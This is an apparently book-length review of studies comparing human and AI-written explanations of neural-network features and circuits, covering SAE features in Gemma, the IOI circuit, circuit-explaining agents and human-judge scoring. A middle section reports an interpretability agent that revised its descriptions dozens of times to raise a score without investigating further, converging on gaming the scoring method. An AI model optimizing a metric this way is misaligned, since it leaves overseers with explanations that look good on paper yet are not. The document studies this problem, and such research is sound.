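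For feature 11, the researcher wrote that "this feature anticipates the next token being related to applications". This explanation scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of patterns in the input. The scoring model had to judge from a text whether Gemma would predict a word about applications at some point in it, and the text alone gives only indirect evidence of Gemma's predictions.

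EleutherAI had found the same problem in 2024 in a feature from another small model, Pythia. The feature activated on various function words and punctuation, and Llama 3 70B at first found no pattern. The feature promoted tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself", so the correct description was that it promotes gendered pronouns. The team pointed out that a scorer given this description would have to predict when Pythia would promote such a pronoun, and concluded that such features need causal tests.

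Delphi's description of feature 11 predicted activations well, but Parkhamchuk and Payne call such descriptions wrong because they miss what the feature does. A researcher who wants to know when the feature will be active would prefer Delphi's description, and this is the only use that detection tests. The human description would be preferable for steering the model.

Features like this can't explain most of the gap, though. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that such features make up about 15% of those they looked at, or about four of the 27. If each lost 30 points, as feature 11 did, they would account for about 4.5 of the 27.1 points by which the researchers trailed Delphi on detection.

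### How the agent came to write like Delphi

The agent had the steering tool and the list of promoted tokens, so it could have found what the researcher found about feature 11, but it rarely used either. It could check its drafts against detection and fuzzing scores, which steering results did not improve.

After the five rounds of testing on feature 7, the agent rephrased its description 45 times in a row in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without investigating further. In other runs, it reached a correct description partway through and then made it worse by revising it. Parkhamchuk and Payne also changed the agent's instructions several times, and with each change its descriptions grew more like Delphi's, because that style scored well.

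This was partly because the agent lost track of early findings in its own record of the work, as runs lasted 60,000 to 350,000 tokens. A tool for saving observations and retrieving them before the final draft consistently helped.

A much simpler script produced the result most damaging to the scores' credibility. It tried several ways of writing a description for each feature, kept whichever scored highest, and beat both Delphi and the agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that everything they tried "converged toward gaming the scoring method rather than producing better explanations".

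That criticism of the script may be slightly unfair, since choosing SASC's descriptions by score had also made them more accurate. Whether the same was true for the Gemma features is unknown, because nobody had correct descriptions to compare against. The agent's result is more troubling, because the agent had tools for investigating further and the score gave it no reason to use them.

### A limit set by the features

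Parkhamchuk and Payne offer two compatible explanations for the human scores. One is that the features limit how well any description can score. An SAE may split one concept over several features or mix unrelated concepts in a single feature, and then no short sentence will cover everything that activates the feature. They call their evidence for this explanation weak.

They grouped the 27 features by the share of each feature's total activation that came from a single token. This share is highest for features that activate on one particular word and lowest for those that activate on many different words. The scores below are averages of the detection, fuzzing and embedding scores.

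| Share from the most common token | Features | Researchers | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 20–50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 10–20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

The machine scores fall steadily as features become more diffuse, so diffuse features are harder to describe, or at least harder for Claude Haiku 4.5 to describe and score. This difficulty could explain why the agent, despite all its tools, did no better than Delphi.

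A limit shared with the machines can't explain why the researchers did worse than both, because they would then have scored about as well as the machines. Their low scores are therefore poor evidence that a limit exists. The table makes this clearer, because the researchers trailed Delphi most, by 19.5 points, on the features dominated by one token, which should be the easiest to describe. Parkhamchuk and Payne write that any method works well on such features and that the gap between methods grows as features become more diffuse, but their figures support neither claim.

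They also take the high correlation between the agent's scores and Delphi's (0.81) to mean that the two wrote in similar styles. That may be true, but the scores would also correlate this highly if some features were easier than others.

Even the automated methods may not have reached the best possible score. The script that tried several strategies scored higher than either. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* proposes that features may seem impossible to explain because most studies ask for a description in one attempt, and it uses agents that refine their descriptions through experiments. The SPAR agent also refined its descriptions without improving its score, but it ran on a small model and tended to optimize for the score.

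*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* criticizes the usual scores for mixing the quality of a feature with the quality of its description, and proposes measuring how interpretable a feature is without writing a description. If the diffuse Gemma features also did badly on such a measure, the case for a limit would be much stronger.

### A scorer that could not use the descriptions

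The paper's other explanation is that the qualities that made the human descriptions good also lowered their scores. Careful researchers noticed that the strongest exemplars looked clean, while the weaker activations, which made up more than 98% of the total, looked different and much noisier. They added qualifications to cover the noise, but the scoring model could not apply them.

Feature 1 is strong evidence for this, at least for the scoring model's failure. The embedding scores and the large deficit on single-token features also support this. A researcher using Neuronpedia is unlikely to miss that a feature responds to one particular word. The researcher much more likely added conditions to the obvious answer, and those conditions lowered the score.

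Length probably wasn't why the researchers' descriptions scored lower. Delphi's descriptions were often long, with lists of tokens and activation values, and they scored highest of all. A model can easily check a list of tokens against a text, but a condition such as "used in a nonstandard way" required Claude Haiku 4.5 to make a judgment about every test text.

Covering weak activations should not have been harmful by itself either, since exemplars from the whole activation range had raised the scores of EleutherAI's GPT-2 descriptions. EleutherAI's explainer presumably used the weaker exemplars to write a broader rule, while the SPAR researchers treated them as exceptions. EleutherAI also thought weak activations were less closely related to a feature's true meaning, especially in smaller dictionaries. The Gemma dictionary is about an eighth the size of the GPT-2 one, so some of what the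 SPAR researchers described may have been noise.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote every machine description that it scored. Its own phrasing may be easier for it to apply than a person's, and the project, unlike Transluce, did not repeat the scoring with another model. But Llama 3 70B both wrote and scored descriptions in EleutherAI's study, and Paulo's descriptions scored about as well there as the models' did. Familiar wording is therefore unlikely to produce a 27-point gap unless the human descriptions were also unusual in some way.

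The SPAR researchers were unusual in writing their explanations to meet five criteria that detection and fuzzing mostly don't measure. Paulo, by contrast, worked on those two tests and described features for them.

### Descriptions that were less accurate than they seemed

Parkhamchuk and Payne do not seriously consider that some of the human descriptions may have been wrong. They call these descriptions better "by the criteria we set out", but they believed in those criteria, and the descriptions were written to meet them. The only direct check they mention is the manual testing of feature 7.

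A careful researcher who tests a feature with invented sentences may find a real but rare effect and give it as much space in the description as the main pattern. Steering can also mislead. If raising a feature far above its normal level makes the model write about applications, the feature may still do something else at its usual levels.

The human-written descriptions averaged 58.0% on detection, which is close to guessing. If inaccuracy were the only cause, the descriptions would have to be nearly worthless, which is hard to reconcile with their embedding score of 85.9%. More plausibly, the scoring model misread many good descriptions, and some others, perhaps including feature 7's, had real faults. How much each problem contributed is unknown.

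A few inexpensive experiments on the same 27 features would help to separate the two causes.

| Experiment | If the scoring model misread good descriptions | If the descriptions were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People answer the detection questions | They do well with the human descriptions | They do badly too |
| Someone shortens each human description to a bare rule with the same content | Scores rise sharply | Scores hardly change |
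| A stronger model does the scoring | The human descriptions gain much more than Delphi's | The gap stays about the same |

For feature 1, the bare rule would be "the phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'". That rule is unlikely to score near 59%. The third experiment already has some support, since EleutherAI found that the same description gets different detection and fuzzing scores from models of different sizes.

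The choice of non-activating texts also matters because random ones are seldom borderline cases. Delphi's documentation describes an option to use texts that are similar in meaning to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. If the researchers described the limits of what activates the feature more accurately, Delphi's lead in scores should shrink with these texts, provided the scoring model can follow the researchers' descriptions. If the lead grew even with people as judges, the researchers' limits were probably wrong.

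None of these experiments would fairly test the description of feature 11, because they all test which texts activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues had already developed an intervention score, which assesses how interpretable the effects of changing a feature are, and found that it explains features that other scores miss. The SPAR comparison didn't include this score. Using it on the handful of features that act mainly on the output could show whether the researchers had found something that Delphi's method could not.

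## Circuits in 2026: agents against published human analyses

Researchers study circuits, sets of components that together carry out one task, to learn how a network's parts combine to produce an answer. In 2026, two teams tested whether AI agents could explain a circuit's components. One team compared the agents' explanations with published human analyses and found that they often agreed. But the model behind the agents could reproduce the best-known analysis from memory, so agreement was weak evidence that the agents had worked out the explanations themselves.

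### Mary, John and the name mover heads

The best-known circuit is for indirect object identification (IOI). In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues described it in GPT-2 small, a smaller version of the model in OpenAI's neuron study. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Most of the work is done by attention heads, components that move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives a weight to every token so far and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. Researchers number heads by layer and position, so head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9. The published account gives 18 of the heads these roles:

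| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | detect the same repetition with help from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
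| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the probability of the names they attend to |

The circuit finds the repeated name, rules it out and outputs the other one. Software can already do much of the search for a circuit's components. Working out what each component does has usually taken several researchers a long time, and agents attempted this task in the 2026 studies.

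### An agent on six published circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) collected six circuits that researchers had already explained. MLPs are the feed-forward parts of each layer and contain the neurons.

| Task | Example | Model | Components | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a drink to" → Mary | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
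| IOI | the same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-Than | "from the year 1732 to the year 17" → above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" → O | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colored Objects | a list of objects, then "What color is the pencil?" | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity Tracking | a list of boxes, then "Box F contains the" | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

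Their agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, and studied one component at a time. It received 20 prompts for the task, the token position to look at, and four tools:

- One tool shows which tokens a head attends to.
- The logit lens treats a component's output $h$ as if it were the model's final state and turns it into probabilities for the next token, $p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h))$, where LN is the model's last normalisation step and $W_U$ the matrix it uses to make predictions. If a head's output turns into "Mary", the head is promoting that name.
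- Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measures how the prediction changes.
- A helper tool lists the tokens in a prompt with their positions.

Only patching tests causal effects, and the agent's instructions required it. In each round, the agent interpreted the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components that had similar descriptions, without running any more experiments.

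In the first results of a sample run on head 9.9, the head attended strongly to whichever person was not giving. The agent then tried other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), changed the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head finds the human who isn't acting and promotes that person's name as the recipient.

This is close to the published role, but it attributes to the head work that earlier heads do. In the human account, the S-inhibition heads determine which name to avoid, and the name mover only copies. An agent that studies one head in isolation can easily make this mistake. The agent also described head 9.9 as specialised for human names, but the published acronym circuit, also in GPT-2 small, includes it among the heads that copy capital letters.

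### A multiple-choice test

GPT-5 was the judge. It read each of the agent's descriptions and matched it to one of the published roles for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues calculated three kinds of accuracy:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose descriptions GPT-5 matched to the published role.
- Cluster functionality accuracy does the same for the groups. GPT-5 matches a group's description to a role, and each component in the group counts as correct if that is its published role.
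- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. An algorithm pairs the agent's groups with the human groups in the way that gives the most overlap, and the score is the share of components that land in the right group.

For the second measure, each group gets a score $s$, the share of its components whose published role is the one that GPT-5 chose for the group. With $m$ groups, the accuracy is the average

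$$\frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_m}{m}$$

If the agent puts three name movers and one S-inhibition head into a group that GPT-5 matches to "name mover", the group scores 0.75.

For comparison, the researchers built a single-pass system. They ran the tools on ten prompts, using randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and gave Claude Opus 4.1 all the results at once. Claude then had to describe the component without running further experiments.

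Both systems did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the human analyses. The agent ran thousands more experiments than the single-pass system but did about as well, with no reliable gain in accuracy.

GPT-5 had only two to seven roles to choose from, which made the test easier than it sounds. In the Greater-Than circuit, all eight heads have one role and all four MLPs have the other, so knowing whether a component is a head or an MLP is enough to identify its role. In Entity Tracking, 40 of the 64 entries are "value fetcher" heads, so a system that gave every component this role would score 62.5%. Claude also sorted components separately for each token position, which settled part of the grouping in advance.

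This comparison could not show an agent outperforming the humans, because the published human analyses were the answer key. Transluce's expert and the SPAR researchers had taken the same test as the machines. Here, any disagreement counted against the agent, even when the published analysis was wrong.

### Published roles that are open to doubt

Sometimes the published analysis was probably wrong. Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M had been labeled a previous-token head in an earlier analysis, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

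That makes "previous-token head" a poor general description. It is weaker evidence against the original analysis, which covered only the head's role in one task. The label still captures a real tendency, because a head with no preference would pick out the previous token far less than 42% of the time in all but very short texts.

The value fetchers in LLaMA-7B are a bigger problem, since they make up most of that circuit. In the published account, they attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output. The researchers tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and one did so in 2%. For five heads, the logit lens gave a wrong object from the prompt as the top prediction in most cases.

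The patching results fit the published role better. Replacing a head's output raised the probability of the correct object by one percentage point or more in at most 18% of examples, so few of these heads often worked against the right answer. Perhaps the 40 heads retrieve the object as a group, although many don't do so individually. If so, an agent that accurately describes one of the weaker heads will disagree with the human label and lose a point.

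### Conclusions without the route to them

Comparing only conclusions also ignores how the agent reached them. The agent wrote prompts that could have proved it wrong, while the single-pass system could not revise its first interpretation. Haklay and colleagues consider this a key advantage of the agent, but their measures did not capture it.

The tie may also mean that experiments did not improve the descriptions, since better descriptions should have raised accuracy somewhat. But the multiple-choice format may have hidden an improvement. Once a description is recognisably closer to "name mover" than to the other five roles, making it more exact does not raise the score. MAIA's test on image neurons had the same weakness.

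Tan (2025) argued in a November talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. Tan's system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether the research follows its own plan, whether the experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings generalise. Such checks could tell a lucky guess from a tested conclusion, which a comparison with published answers can't do.

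### What Claude already knew

The most serious pitfall is that the answers were published before Claude Opus 4.1 was trained. When the researchers asked it about the IOI circuit, with no tools or web access, it listed the heads by number. In the answer they show, it put 16 of the 18 heads in their published roles and wrongly added two heads to the duplicate token group.

The judge, GPT-5, had also memorized some of this information, but less reliably. It named two of the three name movers correctly but mislabeled two duplicate token heads as previous-token heads. This could still affect the judging, because the agent's summary of head 9.9 opens with the head's layer and number. A judge that has memorized what head 9.9 does could match the summary without relying on the rest of it.

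The agent's work showed no sign of the problem. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's vocabulary, although one from the single-pass system used the phrase "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published analysis perfectly, even though the model behind both could recite nearly all of it.

Even without memorised answers, a model can guess how a circuit works. Claude repeatedly failed to recognise the Entity Tracking circuit, but it could sketch how such a circuit would have to work. Some heads would link each object to its box, others would find the box in the question, and later ones would fetch the object. It guessed layers 8 to 11 for the fetching, while the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. But the test was about the heads' roles, and the guess was broadly right about those.

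### Adding noise to the experiments

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that the tools returned for the IOI circuit. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Claude saw the true results at $\alpha = 0$ and only shuffled ones at $\alpha = 1$. In each of three repetitions, both systems did much worse once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, whereas a model reciting the published roles should have scored about the same throughout.

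Below that level accuracy hardly changed, but this does not necessarily point to memory, because the data still contained plenty of information. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the shuffling moves that probability to some unrelated word. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the unrelated word gets about 0.63 and "Mary" about 0.27. If the shuffling is different for each prompt, the unrelated word changes every time while the recipient's name keeps coming up, so a careful reader could find the pattern without having heard of the circuit.

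The experiment is good evidence that Claude wasn't simply reciting, but it can't rule out that memory helped. An agent that partly remembered the answer would also reach it faster when the experimental results were clear and go wrong when they were nonsense. Claude was also instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have discarded what it remembered when the results contradicted it.

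Giving the heads false numbers would be a useful further check. If accuracy stayed the same, Claude could not have been looking up roles by number. But Claude would still know which six roles to expect, and only testing it on an unpublished circuit would remove that advantage.

### Swapping one head for another

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should hardly change the model's predictions.

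A head has two sets of weights that can be swapped separately. The KQ weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the OV weights determine what it copies from them. For each pair of heads, the researchers swapped each set in turn and measured how far the next-token predictions moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) that OpenAI used for its ablation score. The distance between two heads, averaged over 40 examples of the task, is

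$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

A standard measure called the silhouette score then rates a grouping. Let $a$ be a head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head scores

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the grouping gets the average over all heads. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a head scores 0.5. A negative score means that the head would fit better in another group.

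| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average (best) | Single pass, average (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

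(Greater-Than is missing, presumably because all its heads share one role and there is no second group to compare them with.)

The human groups could have scored lower than the systems' groups on this measure, but they scored higher than either system's average on four circuits and about the same on Colored Objects. The lead is small for Pythia, where the agent averaged 0.07 with a spread of 0.10 between runs. Both systems scored well above random grouping on every circuit, though some of that difference may come from sorting heads by token position, which apparently wasn't used to form the random groups.

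The agent's best grouping scored higher than the experts' on three of the five circuits. But each system produced 15 groupings per circuit, and the best was chosen by the same score being reported, while the experts had only one grouping. Best-of-k selection gave SASC and Transluce's explainer the same advantage. The researchers suggest using the score to choose between runs when no human answer exists. That seems sensible, since groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts' on every circuit except the Pythia one, where there was no relation.

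The score rates only how the heads are grouped, so a grouping can score well even when its description is inaccurate. In Entity Tracking, for example, the experts' grouping did well even though most of the value fetchers didn't attend to the correct object most of the time. The 40 heads may be similar to one another even if "fetches the correct object" is a poor description of what many of them do.

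Even the experts' scores are low on a scale that goes up to 1. The experts' groups may be too loose, or swapping may be too harsh a test. The heads that copy the colour in Colored Objects are spread over layers 10 to 21, and a head that learned to read information in the form it takes at layer 10 might not work at layer 21, even if its job is the same. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

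### Circuits compiled from programs

Khan, Kohli and colleagues used artificial circuits to avoid published answers in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* Their benchmark, released in June 2026, has 84 small transformers that carry out short programs, such as counting, sorting or detecting spam keywords. Earlier researchers had compiled the programs into networks, then retrained the networks to make their weights look natural while tracking which component carried out which step. The correct role of each of the 163 components therefore follows from the program. The team left out two IOI circuits from the same collection because a model might have memorised them.

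One of the programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" at each position. For the input c, x, a, the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

The team's agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes code for a causal test. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. For the MLP that marks "x", the agent swapped the MLP's output on an "x" with its output on another letter, and the model behaved almost exactly as if the agent had swapped the letters themselves. After examining every component, the agent gives each a tag and a one-sentence description and infers what the whole program does.

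| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the program | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored the descriptions and the accounts of the programs, and the lower score counted. Human raters largely agreed with the two models on a sample of 10 programs.

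The tag scores overstate how well the agents did. Three of the five tags apply only to MLPs, and the other two apply only to attention heads. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are "mappers", which transform each token's value separately, and 32 of the 43 heads are "aggregators", which summarise several positions. Without examining the network, one could tag every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator and be right 64% of the time. Qwen's 67% is barely better.

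None of the models scored above 0.59 on description quality, the more demanding measure. Nobody asked researchers to explain these circuits with the same tools, so it is unknown how well a person would do.

The whole program is easier to describe correctly, since the agent also sees example inputs and outputs and can guess from those. The team ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits with no prescribed procedure. It described the program correctly as often as HyVE did with the same model, but it ran a causal test on only 15 of the 31 circuits. It relied on observation alone for 12, and for the other four it worked out the program from the examples without loading the network.

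### Good hypotheses, weak tests

The agents were better at proposing explanations than at testing them. On a sample of 17 components, Khan and colleagues rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observations, on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all averaged 1.94. When two annotators rated whether the planned experiments would really test the hypotheses, GPT-5.4 scored 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. (The annotators agreed only moderately about this, so small gaps mean little.)

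A typical weak plan concerned the head that averages the marks for "x". The agent hypothesized that this head computes the running fraction, and planned to disable it and see whether the output changed. That would show that the model's output depends on the head, but not how the head works. Disabling the head could not have exposed the mistake in one of the agents' descriptions, which claimed that the head attends mainly to the "x" positions when it actually attends equally to all positions so far.

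GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but nearly half its code crashed, often because of ordinary programming errors such as mismatched array sizes. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans tested less.

Leaving out the testing stage lowered description quality by 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the model. This small loss is consistent with the March study, in which the agent and the single-pass system tied. The agents reached most of their correct descriptions on the first guess. Tests are still worth requiring because researchers cannot otherwise tell which guesses are correct.

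### A circuit too new to remember

The benchmark's programs are much simpler than what large language models learn by themselves. Khan and colleagues' published dataset, *AgenticInterpBench*, therefore also includes a circuit from Llama-3-8B that answers sums such as "A+B+C=". The paper that identified the circuit came out in 2025, after the reported training cutoffs of the three models Khan's team tested. It didn't give the roles of individual components, so there were no published descriptions to memorise. The team wrote its own descriptions, using experiments on 99 sums that Llama got right.

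The team's circuit has ten components. Three heads each carry one of the numbers to the final token. Disabling the head for A cuts Llama's accuracy from 100% to 19%. Two more heads are backups for C. The team also kept four components that appear important under the logit lens, which shows them promoting the answer or something related to it, but removing any one of them lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

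| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Three people rated the descriptions, and the majority decided. Claude first proposed that head 16.1 was a main carrier of C. Disabling the head had no effect, so Claude proposed instead that it was a backup. It then disabled the head together with the two stronger carriers of C, and accuracy fell further than when it disabled only those two. Claude needed these causal tests to tell the two roles apart, because observation would show the head attending mostly to C in either case.

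Gemini often treated a strong logit-lens signal as proof that a component mattered, the mistake the four decoys were meant to detect. It was the best of the four models at working out the artificial programs, so success on those evidently doesn't carry over to a natural circuit. With ten components, the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 could easily be chance, but Gemini's gap is too large to be.

Claude's eight correct answers are better evidence of real analysis than any score on the IOI circuit, because Claude had to get them from experiments or from general knowledge of how such circuits work. But they were judged correct because they agreed with one team's interpretation of its own experiments. Ziyu Yao, a member of that team, also co-wrote the paper that identified the circuit, and no outside researcher has independently described the ten components.

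## How the comparisons were set up and what decided the winner

Human-written descriptions scored higher in some comparisons since 2023, and machine-written ones in others. The studies differed in too many ways for an average of their results to mean much, but together they suggest that success depended a good deal on how well the description suited the judge. Most of the judges were language models, so it matters how closely such models agree with people.

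The newest comparison is a small survey from September 2026. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked people and Google's Gemma model to describe two features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for images.

### The comparisons side by side

| Study | What the writers explained | Human writers | Evidence and tools | Attempts | Judge | Higher score |
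|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | a sample of GPT-2 XL neurons | paid contractors | text exemplars | apparently one each | GPT-4 as simulator | people, 0.18 to 0.15 |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | 31 BERT factors | researchers who published labels in 2021 | GPT-3 saw short phrases; the people had built the dictionary of factors | people 1; machine 5, chosen by the judge's score | GPT-3, which wrote test phrases | machine, 19 to 12 |
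| Shaham and colleagues, 2024 | 75 neurons in three image models | eight interpretability researchers | the same image tools for both sides | one each | GPT-4 with DALL-E 3; crowd workers in another test | people in two of three models, and in all three with crowd workers |
| The same study | about 21 artificial neurons | the same eight | the same image tools | one each | crowd workers | tie (53% of votes for the machine) |
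| EleutherAI, 2024 | GPT-2 SAE features, 35 by hand and 350 by models | one author | text exemplars | apparently one each | Llama 3 70B | tie |
| Transluce, 2024 | 100 Llama neurons | one author | the same exemplars; the author could also check scores | people about 3; machine 25; both chosen by the judge's score | a fine-tuned Llama simulator, then an untuned one | machine, 0.61 to 0.55 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne, 2025 | 27 Gemma SAE features | interpretability researchers | test prompts and steering for the people and the agent; exemplars for Delphi | one each for the people and Delphi; the agent revised by the judge's score | Claude Haiku 4.5 | machines, 84% and 82% to 68% |
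| Haklay and colleagues, 2026 | 131 attention heads in five circuits | authors of published analyses | the people's own research; attention, logit-lens and patching tools for the agent | people 1 grouping; agent 15 | a formula based on swapping heads | people on four circuits, about equal on one |
| Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026 | two image SAE features | 16 survey participants | people saw pictures; Gemma saw captions | one each | each writer predicted activations from its own description | machine, 0.66 to 0.51 and 0.88 to 0.63 |

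For the circuits, the table gives the head-swapping score rather than the score from Haklay and colleagues' multiple-choice test, because that test treated the human analyses as the correct answers. For the same reason, the table omits the arithmetic circuit that Khan and colleagues studied.

### Writing to suit the judge

In three of these comparisons, the machine (SASC, Transluce's explainer or the SPAR agent) chose or revised its text using the judge's own score, and it beat the people each time. When neither side used the score, people usually won or tied. The circuit study is the cleanest evidence because it includes results for the same agent with and without selection. On average, the agent's groupings scored below the experts' on four of the five circuits, but the best of its 15 groupings beat theirs on three.

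Some automated methods won without selecting from several drafts. Delphi wrote one description per feature and beat the SPAR researchers by 16 points, and Gemma also won with a single attempt. Selection can also improve a description's accuracy as well as its score, since choosing among five drafts made SASC's descriptions of artificial modules more accurate.

People who knew the test well, such as Gonçalo Paulo and Transluce's expert, scored close to the machines. The SPAR researchers, who wrote their explanations to meet other criteria, lost by the widest margin.

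No automated system has clearly beaten humans in a comparison where people judged both sides' descriptions. But only Shaham and colleagues have run such comparisons, so this result could easily be specific to MAIA and its eight rivals.

Eight studies are not enough to separate these influences. The clearest machine wins all date from October 2024 or later, so a simpler explanation could be that the models improved. The value of better tools is just as uncertain. MAIA's experts and the SPAR researchers both ran experiments, and only MAIA's experts did well, but different judges evaluated the two groups.

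Changing one condition at a time would help. Transluce and Shaham's team varied the judge by scoring the same human-written descriptions in more than one way. Haklay and colleagues varied the number of attempts by reporting both the average and the best of the agent's groupings. None of the studies tested the same machine against both novices and experts.

### How few researchers took part

Only Shaham et al. and the SPAR project recruited several interpretability researchers to write descriptions for the comparison. The other human writers were contractors, survey participants, a single author of the study, or researchers who had already published their analyses for other reasons. A claim that AI "beats humans" at this task is therefore based on comparisons with very few people who do it professionally.

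The studies also show little about how much people who write explanations differ from one another. In Shaham and colleagues' study, only one expert explained each neuron. The survey is the exception, because all 16 participants worked on the same two features. On the feature for water, their scores had a standard deviation of 0.31, larger than the 0.25 gap between their average and Gemma's score. Researchers would presumably vary less, but if their scores varied even a fifth as much, a different expert could have changed Transluce's result.

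### Human judges and the full range of activations

Human raters are the obvious alternative if model judges are suspect, but the usual human test is weak. Raters look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and decide whether the description fits them. As Oikarinen and colleagues pointed out, this measures only recall. Raters never see an input that fits the description but leaves the neuron inactive, so they can't notice that a description is too broad. They also don't see inputs that activate the neuron weakly. Shaham and colleagues' test with photographs was better because crowd workers had to tell the pictures that activated a neuron most from random ones, but it too left out weak activations.

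*Beyond Top Activations*, a University of California San Diego paper presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, describes how people can judge a description across a neuron's whole range of activations. Raters mark which images contain the concept the description names, and the score is the correlation between their labels and the neuron's activations.

Having people rate every image is expensive. Each rating costs 0.4 cents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Collecting three ratings for each of 50,000 images would cost $600 per description, or $600,000 for a thousand descriptions.

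Most of that money would buy almost nothing, because few images contain any given concept. The correlation is the average of $\bar{a}_i\bar{c}_i$ over all images, where $\bar{a}_i$ is the activation on image $i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ the concept label, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Images for which this product is large affect the result most. The researchers therefore show raters each image with a probability of roughly

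$$q(x_i) \propto |\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i|$$

The researchers don't know the labels in advance, so they use guesses from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose which images to sample. They spread a fifth of the sampling probability evenly over all images in case SigLIP is wrong. They then weight each rating to correct for sampling some images more often than others. This method reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

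The other difficulty is that the workers gave the wrong label about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, one worker labelling all 50,000 would mark it as present in about 39 of those 50, but also in about 11,500 images that don't contain it. The resulting correlation would be close to zero even for a perfect description.

The researchers deal with this by estimating the probability that the concept is really there. If $\beta$ is the probability before anyone has rated the image, $\eta$ the error rate, and $k$ of three raters said yes, the estimate is

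$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{3-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{3-k} + (1-\beta)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{3-k}}$$

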